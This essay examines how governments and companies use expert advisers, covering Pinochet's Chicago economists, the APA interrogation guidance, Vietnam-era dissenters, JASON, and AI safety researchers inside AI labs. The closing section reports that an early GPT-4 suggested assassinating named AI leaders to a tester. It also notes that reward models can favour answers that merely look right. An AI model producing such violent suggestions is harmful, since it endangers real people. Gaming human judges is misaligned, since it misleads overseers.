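Milton Friedman, the most famous of the Chicago professors, visited Chile for six days in March 1975. He met the president, General Augusto Pinochet, on 21 March and told him that only a "shock treatment" would end inflation, according to a book excerpt in ProMarket. Pinochet worried about the unemployment this would cause, but asked Friedman for his opinion in writing. In his reply of 21 April, reprinted in Spanish as *Milton Friedman y sus recomendaciones a Pinochet*, Friedman (1975) proposed cutting government spending by 25% within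 six months, so that the government could stop creating money to cover its deficit. He thought this could end inflation in months, and recommended relief for the poorest people it hurt.

That April Pinochet gave his finance minister, Jorge Cauas, wide authority over economic policy and made de Castro minister of economy. Sáez left the government. Cauas announced the shock programme at the end of the month, days after the date on Friedman's letter. The letter is unlikely to have caused the decision, because Pinochet had already prepared for it with the reshuffle. The Brooklyn Rail (2026) argues that the visit did not cause the change either, because Chilean economists had already worked out the programme and begun to apply it. Friedman may still have made it easier for Pinochet to overrule the gradualists, but the timing suggests that he mainly lent his authority to the programme.

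Friedman was aware of this risk. By his own account, he declined honorary degrees from two Chilean universities because people might take his acceptance as approval of the regime. People took his meeting with Pinochet as approval anyway.

The economy shrank by about 13% in 1975. Inflation was still about 174% in 1976 and fell to around 30% only in 1978. *The failure of shock therapy during the Chilean military dictatorship (1974–1979)*, a 2024 article in a United Nations economic journal, therefore judged the policy a failure by Friedman's own forecast. The economists went on to cut most tariffs to 10%, sell hundreds of state companies and replace state pensions with private accounts. Although Pinochet adopted their programme for a smaller state, he exempted the part of the state he depended on. The armed forces kept their own pension system, and the state kept its large copper mines, whose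 exports helped to pay for weapons.

In 1979 de Castro, now finance minister, fixed the exchange rate at 39 pesos to the dollar to bring inflation down further. This was his own choice, and Friedman, who generally favoured floating rates, criticised it in his memoirs. Chilean prices kept rising faster than American ones, so imports became cheap and exporters struggled. Pinochet dismissed de Castro in 1982, shortly before a severe currency and banking crisis. According to *Milton Friedman in Chile* (2020), the crisis put the Chicago group's influence at risk. The government raised tariffs again and took over failing banks, and from 1985 it returned to a more pragmatic version of the programme.

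### Did the economists prolong the dictatorship?

The economists wanted low inflation, open trade and a state that had fewer favours to give. Many also believed that economic freedom would eventually support political freedom. No elected government had been willing to try their full programme. In *Le leader des Chicago Boys*, Larrouqué (2026) credits de Castro with being the first anywhere to apply such policies.

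Pinochet gained a coherent policy and ministers who could not easily become rivals, because they had no party or troops behind them. They could also present painful measures as technical necessities, which suited a government that had banned political argument. Their reputation helped Chile borrow from foreign banks when many governments shunned the country.

Letelier argued that the repression and the economic programme depended on each other, since no government could have imposed such losses on workers who were free to organise. Agents of Pinochet's secret police killed him with a car bomb in Washington a few weeks after the article appeared. Friedman later took the opposite view, pointing out that free markets had brought prosperity and that a democratic government had then replaced the junta. Montes (2023) also sees Friedman's role more favourably. He thinks the meeting with Pinochet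 has tainted how people see Friedman's visits to Chile, and that the country may have influenced Friedman more than he influenced it.

For the 1970s, Letelier has the better case. The government had banned strikes and shut Congress before it imposed the shock, and the recovery that followed helped Pinochet win approval for a new constitution in 1980, in a vote held without electoral registers. The argument that the economists helped end the dictatorship is weaker. Mass protests began in 1983, after their exchange-rate policy had collapsed. Pinochet lost power because the 1980 constitution required a plebiscite on his rule, and he lost it in 1988 even though the economy was growing. Brazil's generals, who ran a much more state-directed economy, had left office three years earlier.

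However, the elected governments that followed Pinochet kept most of the programme, and in 1993 Harberger said that all the major parties accepted its main ideas. This shows that people who rejected the patron could still value the advice, though it does not justify the way Pinochet imposed it.

Pinochet and the economists had similar aims on economic policy, and he did not deceive them about what kind of ruler he was. He repurposed their work only to the extent that they hoped it would lead to political freedom. Chile is a clearer example of a patron selecting advisers than of one repurposing their work. Democratic politicians had rejected much the same ideas from these economists, whose influence grew when Pinochet took power.

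### How research supports decisions already made

Pinochet's government both followed its economists' advice and used their standing to defend its policies. Researchers often cite the American sociologist Carol Weiss's distinction between three uses of research, according to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012). Instrumental use means applying research directly to a decision. Conceptual use means that research changes how officials think about a problem, perhaps years later. Tactical use includes citing research to support a position or to attack someone else's.

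Weiss had earlier identified seven meanings of research use in her 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, which AcaWiki summarises. She distinguished using findings as political ammunition from using the mere existence of a study, for example to delay a decision while research continues. She did not think using findings as ammunition was improper. If all sides can see the research and nobody distorts it, it can strengthen the side with the better evidence.

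Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, further distinguished between an organisation's use of research to support a particular policy, which she called substantiating, and its use of research to show that it is competent and deserves its budget and powers, which she called legitimizing. Despite the names, legitimation as defined at the start is closer to her "substantiating" than to her "legitimizing". She also suggested signs that would let an observer tell these uses apart.

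| Purpose | How officials choose topics | Who takes an interest | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To improve decisions | By what they need to know | Officials who make the decisions | Unimportant |
| To give the organisation authority | By what outsiders expect | Few decision-makers | Wide |
| To support a particular policy | By what opponents dispute | Senior officials, mainly in the conclusions | Selective |

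Boswell tested these signs on the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply data on immigration and asylum. She interviewed nine officials, surveyed ten and observed three meetings. The Commission had given the network a very broad task and at first wanted independent, well-known researchers to run it. National governments preferred to send their own officials. The network's first major study, on the effects of immigration on European societies, was so controversial that the Commission cancelled its launch.

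Later studies had narrower subjects, but some still came too late. The network published one on the reception of asylum seekers after the relevant law was in force. Few of the Commission's policy staff knew about the network's work, while the Commission sent glossy brochures to members of the European Parliament and others. Senior officials were more interested in sensitive topics such as migrant health workers, where joint research might get governments used to the idea of cooperating.

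Boswell concluded that the Commission had used the network mainly to gain authority, and later also to support its policies. She chose an organisation and a subject where she expected to find such uses, and presented the case as an illustration. Late reports and unread studies can also result from poor management, so her signs are most useful in combination. One could apply them to a company's ethics board by asking who reads its advice before a decision and how widely the company advertises the board.

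### The psychologists' guidance on interrogation

After reports of abuse at Guantánamo Bay and Abu Ghraib, the American Psychological Association appointed a task force in 2005 to decide whether psychologists could ethically assist in national security interrogations. Six of the nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. After meeting for a weekend, the task force concluded that psychologists could advise interrogators as long as they took no part in torture or other cruel treatment. It also claimed that psychologists' presence helped keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective.

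The Defense Department soon benefited from this conclusion. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to participate directly in interrogations, and the department responded that it would prefer to use psychologists.

In 2014 the American Psychological Association commissioned an outside inquiry led by David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, concluded that some of the association's officials had secretly worked with Defense Department officials to produce guidance no stricter than the department wanted. They found that the association's main motive was to "curry favor" with the department, which employed many psychologists, and that it also wanted good publicity and room for the profession to grow. PsychiatryOnline reported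 that the association had also colluded with the CIA, but Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report* described the CIA's part as smaller, and the review's central finding concerned the Defense Department.

Four people named in the report replied that October: the retired colonels Morgan Banks, Debra Dunivin and Larry James, and Russ Newman, a former official of the association. In their response, quoted in the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report*, they called Hoffman's report a "rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief" and said he had ignored the military's own restrictive rules on interrogation. If those rules already prohibited abuse, guidance that matched them was not lax. Several of those named in the report later sued for defamation.

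Their objection matters because the charge that the association weakened its ethics depends on what military rules allowed at the time. But the objection does not fully answer Hoffman, because the military could change its rules at will and had done so more than once since 2001. A professional body can discipline a psychologist even when his employer approves of what he did, so a stricter standard would have protected prisoners if the military loosened its rules. Guidance that only follows the patron's rules lends them the adviser's authority without placing any further limit on the patron.

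Not everyone on the task force shared the association's aim. Michael Wessells and Jean Maria Arrigo, two of the civilian members, had joined believing they would be setting limits. Wessells resigned in 2006 because he thought that staying would lend legitimacy to the association's silence on abuse. Arrigo publicly criticised the process the following year.

In August 2015 the association's council voted 156 to 1, with seven abstentions, to bar psychologists from national security interrogations (Rhodes 2015, *APA votes 156-1 to end psychologists' participation in interrogation*). James cast the only vote against. *In the Immediate Wake of Hoffman's Independent Review* (2020) describes continuing differences among psychologists over the report's conclusions, so the margin overstates how far they agreed about the report.

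### Do officials act on evidence?

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how officials usually treat research. Two sets of field evidence come closer.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors could buy the results of policy evaluations. They were willing to pay, valued larger studies more and changed their beliefs when they learned the findings. They did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, even though a policy that works in one may not work in the other.

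In another experiment, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session on a simple policy, sending taxpayers payment reminder letters. A mayor's attendance made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Columbia Business School reports this as a 33% increase, which implies that about three in ten municipalities would have used the letters without the session.

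This is good evidence that research can change policy and that officials do not simply look for support for what they already believe. But reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and they bring in money, so nearly every mayor would want them to work. The experiment cannot show how mayors would treat unwelcome findings, or whether they would comply with a burdensome condition. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021) also warns of a danger in this openness, since interested parties could influence local officials by giving them selected evidence.

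American cities responded less to what they learned. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 cities had run with a team specialising in "nudges", small changes to the wording or design of official messages. Although the cities had results for their own residents, they adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

The strength of the evidence made little difference. According to the paper's figures in Collins (2024), *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, cities adopted 25% of the changes that appeared to make things worse. Whether a city had already been sending the message mattered most. Cities kept about two-thirds of changes to existing letters and emails, but only about one in eight new messages.

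A city that already sends a letter every year can easily keep the new wording, while a new letter needs somebody to take responsibility for it. DellaVigna and colleagues found this explanation more convincing than the suspicion that cities ran the trials to look scientific and never meant to use the results. The same pattern appeared for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so cost was not the main obstacle. Experts and city staff who tried to predict the results expected evidence to matter more than it did.

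## How advisers who stay inside stop objecting

Some advisers who disagree with a patron stay for years but object less and less, or in ways that no longer affect decisions, so the patron does not have to replace them. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how this happened in Washington between 1961 and 1966, when Thomson was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. He wanted to know how able and decent officials had produced a disastrous war, and what had happened to those who doubted it.

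### The doubters in Washington

The American government had few real experts on Vietnam. Senate committees had attacked diplomats who had reported frankly on the Chinese Nationalists during the Second World War, and the State Department had lost its best China specialists. Diplomats in Saigon remembered this when they had to describe the failings of Diem's government, and their ambassador, Frederick Nolting, refused to approve such reports.

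As the war grew more important, cabinet secretaries and presidential assistants took over the decisions. They skimmed briefing papers in the back seats of limousines, and in a crisis they considered the papers too sensitive for specialists to review. Energetic "can-do guys" replaced experts who had become pessimistic. Leaders had some reason to involve few people, since a leak could wreck a negotiation and the leaders would have to answer for the result. But this excluded many of the people most likely to object.

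Some doubters stayed in senior posts, and their colleagues made them feel welcome. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. Before each escalation, the others asked him to speak. This let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and the others feel they had given him a fair hearing, and the escalation went ahead. Johnson reportedly greeted his aide Bill Moyers at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's superior called him his "favorite dove", which Thomson admits he enjoyed.

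Ball later objected to being described as a devil's advocate. In his memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), he explained that Johnson called him that so outsiders who heard about his opposition would not think the administration was divided. He resented writers who treated his long effort to get the country out of Vietnam as an exercise. Johnson seems to have listened to him. In July 1965 he let Ball argue at length against sending many more troops, and questioned him closely before deciding to send them. Still, the label made it easier for everyone else to discount Ball's sincere dissent.

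Thomson called the pressure on advisers to keep quiet the effectiveness trap. An official's effectiveness is his ability to get things done, which depends on his training, style and connections, and he can lose it by objecting too often. He therefore keeps quiet on one issue so that he can be effective on a later one. He avoids resigning for the same reason, because he might still prevent a few bad things from inside the government. American officials also can't fall back on a seat in the legislature when they resign, as British ministers can.

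Staying silent to save influence for a later issue can be sound for any single decision. But an official who finds the same reasons for silence when the later issue arrives may never object. This is likely in a war that grows in small steps, because no one step looks important enough to justify using up his influence.

The White House also used its doubters to calm critics of the war, because they could talk to them sympathetically. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working time on public relations. He drafted replies to prominent opponents of the war and met delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself received the Women's Strike for Peace. The doubters were ordered to keep such people away from busy policymakers, most of whom had no doubts. In September 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called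 *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

### Troops instead of bombing, and bombing instead of troops

In late 1964 and early 1965, some State Department planners who wanted peace strongly opposed bombing North Vietnam. They proposed sending American ground troops to the South instead, to give the United States something to trade away at an early peace conference. Many military officers opposed another land war in Asia and proposed bombing. Other civilians who wanted peace also supported bombing, hoping it would force Hanoi to negotiate. By late 1965 the United States was bombing the North and sending ever more troops to the South, and no negotiations were in sight.

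Each group had paired its objection with a counterproposal, and the government could accept both counterproposals while ignoring both objections. The two policies also supported each other. The first Marine combat units landed in March 1965 to guard the air base at Da Nang, which American aircraft were using for the bombing. Thomson presents the episode as a miscalculation and does not say that the planners were protecting their influence. They may have believed in their plans. But an adviser who feels he must offer something positive to get a hearing also risks having his proposal accepted and his objection ignored.

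In *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy*, Wohlstetter (1968) explained the war's growth differently. When the military asked for more troops or fewer restrictions, the government repeatedly granted part of the request without changing its objective. On this view, the problem was that officials habitually compromised over how much force to use without asking what it was for.

Thomson's evidence is his own testimony as a participant. He had reason to explain why he and his friends stayed so long, though he is frank about his own wishful thinking. He does not compare Vietnam with decisions that turned out well, where doubters may have behaved in much the same way. Wohlstetter, answering another critic of the war, pointed out that the United States had also declined to intervene in many places, including China in the late 1940s. Habits common to all large bureaucracies therefore cannot explain Vietnam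 on their own.

In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued instead that the presidents heard the pessimists and understood the poor odds, but thought that losing South Vietnam would be worse. If so, louder objections from Ball might have changed little. Thomson himself allows that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept quiet.

### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

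In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaint, argument or protest (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and therefore more likely to use voice.

Hirschman was puzzled that Nigeria's railways stayed inefficient despite competition from trucks. He concluded that the competition had removed the customers who would have complained most, while public money protected the railways from the loss of business. This is an argument for advisers to stay, since a government that loses its strongest critics may find it easier to continue its policies.

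Leaving also helps an official less than it helps a customer. A railway customer who switches to trucks escapes the bad service, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Hirschman saw that such an official may think he has more reason to stay as the policy gets worse. But drawing on Thomson's essay, Hirschman argued that a dissenting official who stays becomes predictable and loses his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

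An invented example shows why a threat to resign weakens. Suppose a public resignation would do a patron 100 units of harm. The patron thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser would never resign, and otherwise a 50% chance that he would carry out any given threat. The chance of a resignation is then 25%, so the expected harm from ignoring the threat is 25 units. If giving way would do 30 units of harm, the patron ignores the threat.

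An adviser who threatens to resign over a large issue and then stays loses influence over smaller ones. In the patron's estimate, the chance that he is someone who never resigns rises to two-thirds, and the chance that he will carry out his next threat falls to about 17%. The patron will now ignore him even on a matter where giving way would lose the patron only 20, although he would have conceded it before.

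A quiet resignation puts little pressure on a patron either. Ball left in autumn 1966 without a public protest. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) describes how George Kistiakowsky, who had hoped the electronic barrier would help end the war, also left government service quietly. He kept writing to other scientists about politics but avoided outspoken activism.

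### What open disagreement cost Oppenheimer

After the war, Robert Oppenheimer chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In October 1949 they recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, in a secret report sent through the proper channel. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead.

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past links with communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after building it became government policy.

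A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in private in April and May 1954. Vannevar Bush told the board that no man should be barred from serving his country for expressing strong opinions. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance, partly because the majority considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result four to one. Its majority cited his associations and defects in his character, and denied relying on his opinions. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

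The security concern about Oppenheimer was real, since he admitted having lied to security officers in 1943 about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviet Union. But the Atomic Energy Commission had known of the incident in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb and the McCarthy era's suspicion of officials both came later.

The hearing did not silence scientific advisers altogether. Bridger describes how physicists such as Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi welcomed new advisory posts after the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellite in 1957. They used these posts to press President Eisenhower for a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States ratified a partial ban in 1963. Persuasion from inside probably helped in this case, under presidents who were open to arms control.

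When some of his science advisers publicly opposed an antiballistic missile system and a supersonic airliner, President Nixon dismantled the White House advisory system that Eisenhower had built. By then, the advisers' public opposition had helped end congressional funding for the airliner, but their successors had less independence.

### The study of tactical nuclear weapons

The best evidence for staying inside JASON seems to be its 1966 study of tactical nuclear weapons, which JASON members later cited as proof of their good influence. In Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, Freeman Dyson, one of the study's four authors, recalled how it began. At a cocktail party, Maxwell Taylor, a retired general who advised Johnson, said it might be fun to drop a nuclear weapon occasionally and see how the other side reacted. This terrified Dyson and his colleagues, though he was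 not sure Taylor was serious.

Gomer, another co-author, explains in *What is JASON?* that they thought using nuclear weapons would be immoral but expected this argument to have little effect on those in power. They therefore argued on military grounds that enemy fighters were too widely scattered to offer many good targets, while American troops lived in compact bases that a small nuclear weapon could destroy.

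Deitchman's belief that the study ended talk of using nuclear weapons is weak evidence. He was describing only what he happened to hear, and he could not remember whether anyone had discussed the nuclear findings with McNamara. The written report is dated March 1967, so any effect in the autumn of 1966 must have come from briefings or drafts.

Later events also count against him. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) uses declassified papers to reconstruct the American response when North Vietnamese forces threatened the base at Khe Sanh. On 1 February 1968 General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked commanders in the Pacific whether the area had suitable targets for nuclear weapons, though he thought the weapons would probably not be needed. Admiral Ulysses Sharp replied that a secret group in Okinawa was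 already planning for their use, under the code name Fracture Jaw.

Johnson learned how far the planning had gone only after a senator's remarks started rumours in the press. He was furious, and on 12 February Sharp ordered the work to stop. Johnson did not want to be asked to use nuclear weapons, and nothing in Milonopoulos's account suggests that he needed the JASON study to persuade him. When an interviewer raised Khe Sanh, Deitchman replied that the Americans had so much conventional firepower there that nuclear weapons would have been unnecessary.

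Dyson did not know whether the study had any effect. He thought only that it would strengthen the case of anyone in the Pentagon who wanted to resist Taylor's suggestion, a more modest claim that is easier to believe. The CIA had already given the government a similarly pessimistic assessment in March 1966.

*JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) describes harsher critics, physicists in France and Italy who disrupted lectures by JASON members in 1972. Some of them had investigated American bombs for an unofficial war crimes tribunal, and they argued that the Pentagon had drawn JASON into approving weapons that killed civilians. They thought JASON's influence was an illusion. The nuclear study does not refute them, because the government had little intention of using nuclear weapons and so gave up little by accepting advice against using them.

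### Why some JASON members resigned

Kistiakowsky and Henry Kendall, one of the barrier's designers, both resigned from the Pentagon's Vietnam project. In the oral history interview *Henry Kendall* (Aaserud, 1986), Kendall said he left because the government was paying no real attention to the facts. He thought Kistiakowsky had recognised this sooner because he was better at politics, and said that he himself would have left earlier if he had known. He was not ashamed of the work and said he would do it again in similar circumstances.

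Kendall left JASON some years later on friendly terms. He had concluded that insiders can offer advice but have little chance of forcing it on a government that dislikes it. By then he was helping to run the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group founded in 1969. Although he was losing faith in his inside role when the group began, he still had a security clearance, so he avoided its work on nuclear strategy and organised its environmental work instead.

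Other members left JASON for different reasons. The summary of *Interview of Richard Blankenbecler* (Aaserud, 1987) attributes the physicist's resignation to disillusionment after the group's work on Vietnam. According to Dyson, the astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter objected less to the barrier than to any association with a government that was behaving so badly.

Dyson drew the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. His work for Britain's Bomber Command in the Second World War had taught him that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. He also believed he had done nothing wrong and feared that resigning would make him look guilty.

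Kendall's reason was practical and could have changed if the Pentagon had started to listen, whereas Salpeter's did not depend on whether anyone followed his advice. Dyson's reason for staying is the hardest to test, because if bad conduct is always a reason to stay, nothing the patron does can persuade the adviser to leave.

### Do devil's advocates improve decisions?

Experiments give some support to appointing a critic. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan asked groups of business students to solve a company's strategic problem. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups told to reach a consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. Charles Schwenk combined the results of many such experiments in 1990 and found that a devil's advocate was more useful than unchallenged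 expert advice.

Sincere critics appear to be more effective than assigned ones. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group and people the group knew were playing a role. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking, while the role-players tended to make others think of more arguments for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that real disagreement also did more than an assigned critic to make groups look for evidence against their first choice.

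Ball's dissent was sincere, but Johnson presented him as playing a role, so Ball may have lost some of the advantage of meaning what he said. The experiments cannot establish this, because their participants had no careers at stake and did not face the same critic year after year. In many of the experiments, the group also made the decision. The political scientist Alexander George noted that an earlier experiment on conflict in committees had also not tested what happens when a leader hears the discussion and then decides alone, as a president does.

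George doubted that devil's advocates were much use, partly because of Thomson's essay. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that a president organise a balanced debate between advisers who really disagree. Each side would need comparable skill, information and access to the president, or the strongest department would win.

In the summer of 1964, President Johnson asked his advisers for as wide a range of options on Vietnam as possible. Thomson recalls that they gave him one serious option, bombing the North, and two that nobody could choose, which amounted to blowing up the world or running away. In October, Ball wrote a long memorandum against escalation, but he sent it to three senior colleagues rather than to Johnson, who did not see it until early 1965. By then the president's main advisers had united behind bombing.

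### Signs of influence and accommodation

Ball's experience shows that being heard is poor evidence of influence. Before a meeting, an adviser can write down what he wants the patron to change, such as a number of troops, a budget or a date, and check afterwards whether it changed. If the others in the meeting regularly invite his objections and then do what they had planned, they are probably inviting them for their own comfort.

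An adviser can also look at how he spends his time. Thomson's colleague knew more about Indochina than most of the people making decisions, but he spent most of his days with people who had no power over policy. An adviser who spends more time explaining the policy to its critics than telling the patron what they think has begun doing public relations for it.

An adviser who changes his argument to suit the patron has not necessarily accommodated him. Changing the recommendation itself is more worrying. The nuclear study made a military case instead of a moral one, but it still recommended against using the weapons. The State Department planners who opposed bombing made a larger concession when they proposed sending troops, because the patron could send the troops and bomb as well.

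A patron's agreement is better evidence of influence when the patron has to give something up. The Pentagon could easily accept advice against using nuclear weapons because it was unlikely to use them. Deitchman's inference also shows why an adviser who believes he prevented something should look for evidence such as a cancelled plan or a written order, since he may only have stopped hearing about it.

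Finally, an adviser can decide in advance what would make him leave, and tell somebody he trusts. During 1965 and 1966, Thomson and others kept telling themselves that peace talks would begin within six months. If they had written down a deadline, they would have known when that hope had failed.

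## Safety research and safety proposals inside AI companies

Many people who warned about advanced AI later founded, funded or joined the companies that build it. Comparing their proposals with what a company adopted is a fairer way to judge their influence than relying on their admirers or critics, who both tend to exaggerate it.

### Warnings and the founding of three companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer, has long argued that machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity unless somebody first learns how to control their goals. In 2010 he introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first backers. Cade Metz describes the meeting in *Genius Makers* (2021). In a social media post of February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate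 the technology he feared, and had also been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was recalling events from years earlier, and by then Yudkowsky was a prominent critic of companies like Altman's. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines before he met Thiel, and he and Hassabis might have raised money elsewhere.

OpenAI's case is better documented because Altman explained his thinking at the time. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In May he told Elon Musk in an email that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email later became public through a lawsuit. That December, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI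 as a non-profit.

Bostrom had warned that competing projects would be tempted to spend less on safety, and he favoured cooperation between them. Altman and Musk accepted his warning about the danger and his view that the technology should benefit everyone, but they started a competing project. They had a reason to, since Google was far ahead and had already bought DeepMind. Altman's blog shows that he took Bostrom's book seriously, but not that he would have acted differently without it.

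Dario and Daniela Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that safety researchers needed to work with the most capable models. It said it had trained its first chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but used it for safety research before releasing it. As with OpenAI, people who worried about an AI race entered it because they expected other competitors to be less careful.

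When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. They had leverage then because Google wanted both the company and its staff. But Google never published the board's membership, and according to press accounts the board met only once. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence. Google had separately promised in its published principles not to build AI weapons, but it removed that promise in 2025.

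### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known technique to pass from safety research into commercial products. A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because some web pages continue that way. Developers therefore train it on good answers that people have written. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer.

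If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Finally, the developers train the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange answers that score well only because the reward model makes mistakes.

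Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but cannot define in a formula. In one experiment, a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in less than an hour by making about 900 comparisons between short video clips of its movements.

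OpenAI then applied the method to language. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. It used much the same method for ChatGPT, released that November, and its competitors built their chatbots in similar ways.

Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended his part in this in an online essay. He thought researchers had to make the simple method work before they could study its failures or build better methods, such as using AI to help people judge answers they could not assess alone. He also thought the simple method still had little commercial importance. He argued that companies could have gained much of the benefit by training models to copy good examples, and that somebody else would have developed the method once it became valuable. But he did not think every improvement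 to it made AI safer, and he wanted researchers to show which serious failure their work addressed.

Critics replied in the comments on his essay that ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product yet and had done the most to attract investment. One thought it reasonable to attribute $10 billion of investment to it. The same critic guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total. People also disagreed about why ChatGPT had succeeded, since earlier chatbots had relied on much weaker underlying models.

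A commenter also supported the claim that others would have done the same work, and thought John Schulman would have developed this method or something equally good. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success.

Christiano's argument about replacement is stronger than his argument about commercial importance. Several teams had the skills and motive to develop the method. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions is worth a great deal to a company selling a chatbot, and nobody knows how successful ChatGPT would have been without it.

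Christiano and his colleagues had proposed training AI systems on human comparisons as a first step towards supervising work that people cannot easily check. Companies adopted this method much faster than they solved the harder problem, and people who compare answers can still reward one that merely looks right. However, the 2017 paper set no conditions on the method's use, so this is a weaker case of partial adoption than it may seem.

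The method also trains a model towards whatever its developers choose to reward. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI first trained to be helpful and only later trained to refuse harmful requests. When a tester with access to the earlier version posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some of them. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version.

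Guest and colleagues also warn of a "dangerous valley", in which safety research makes a system reliable enough for a company to release profitably but not safe enough for the public. They advise governments and charities to fund work that reduces large risks more than it improves products, since companies already have an incentive to improve their products.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

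In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. It gave them four years to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It also promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the four years.

This was less than a fifth of the company's future computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing time by July 2023. The team would receive 20, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If the company later used 200 units a year, the team's share would be 2.5%.

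The team apparently did not receive even that much. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, that it had never come close to getting the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Some of these people also said that OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter.

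Leike's statement supports part of the report. He and Sutskever left that month, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever's reasons for leaving are less clear, because he had also joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman the previous November. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it, and said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its other work.

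Other safety researchers left OpenAI that year. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After *Vox* reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI released former employees from them. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) not to use such agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

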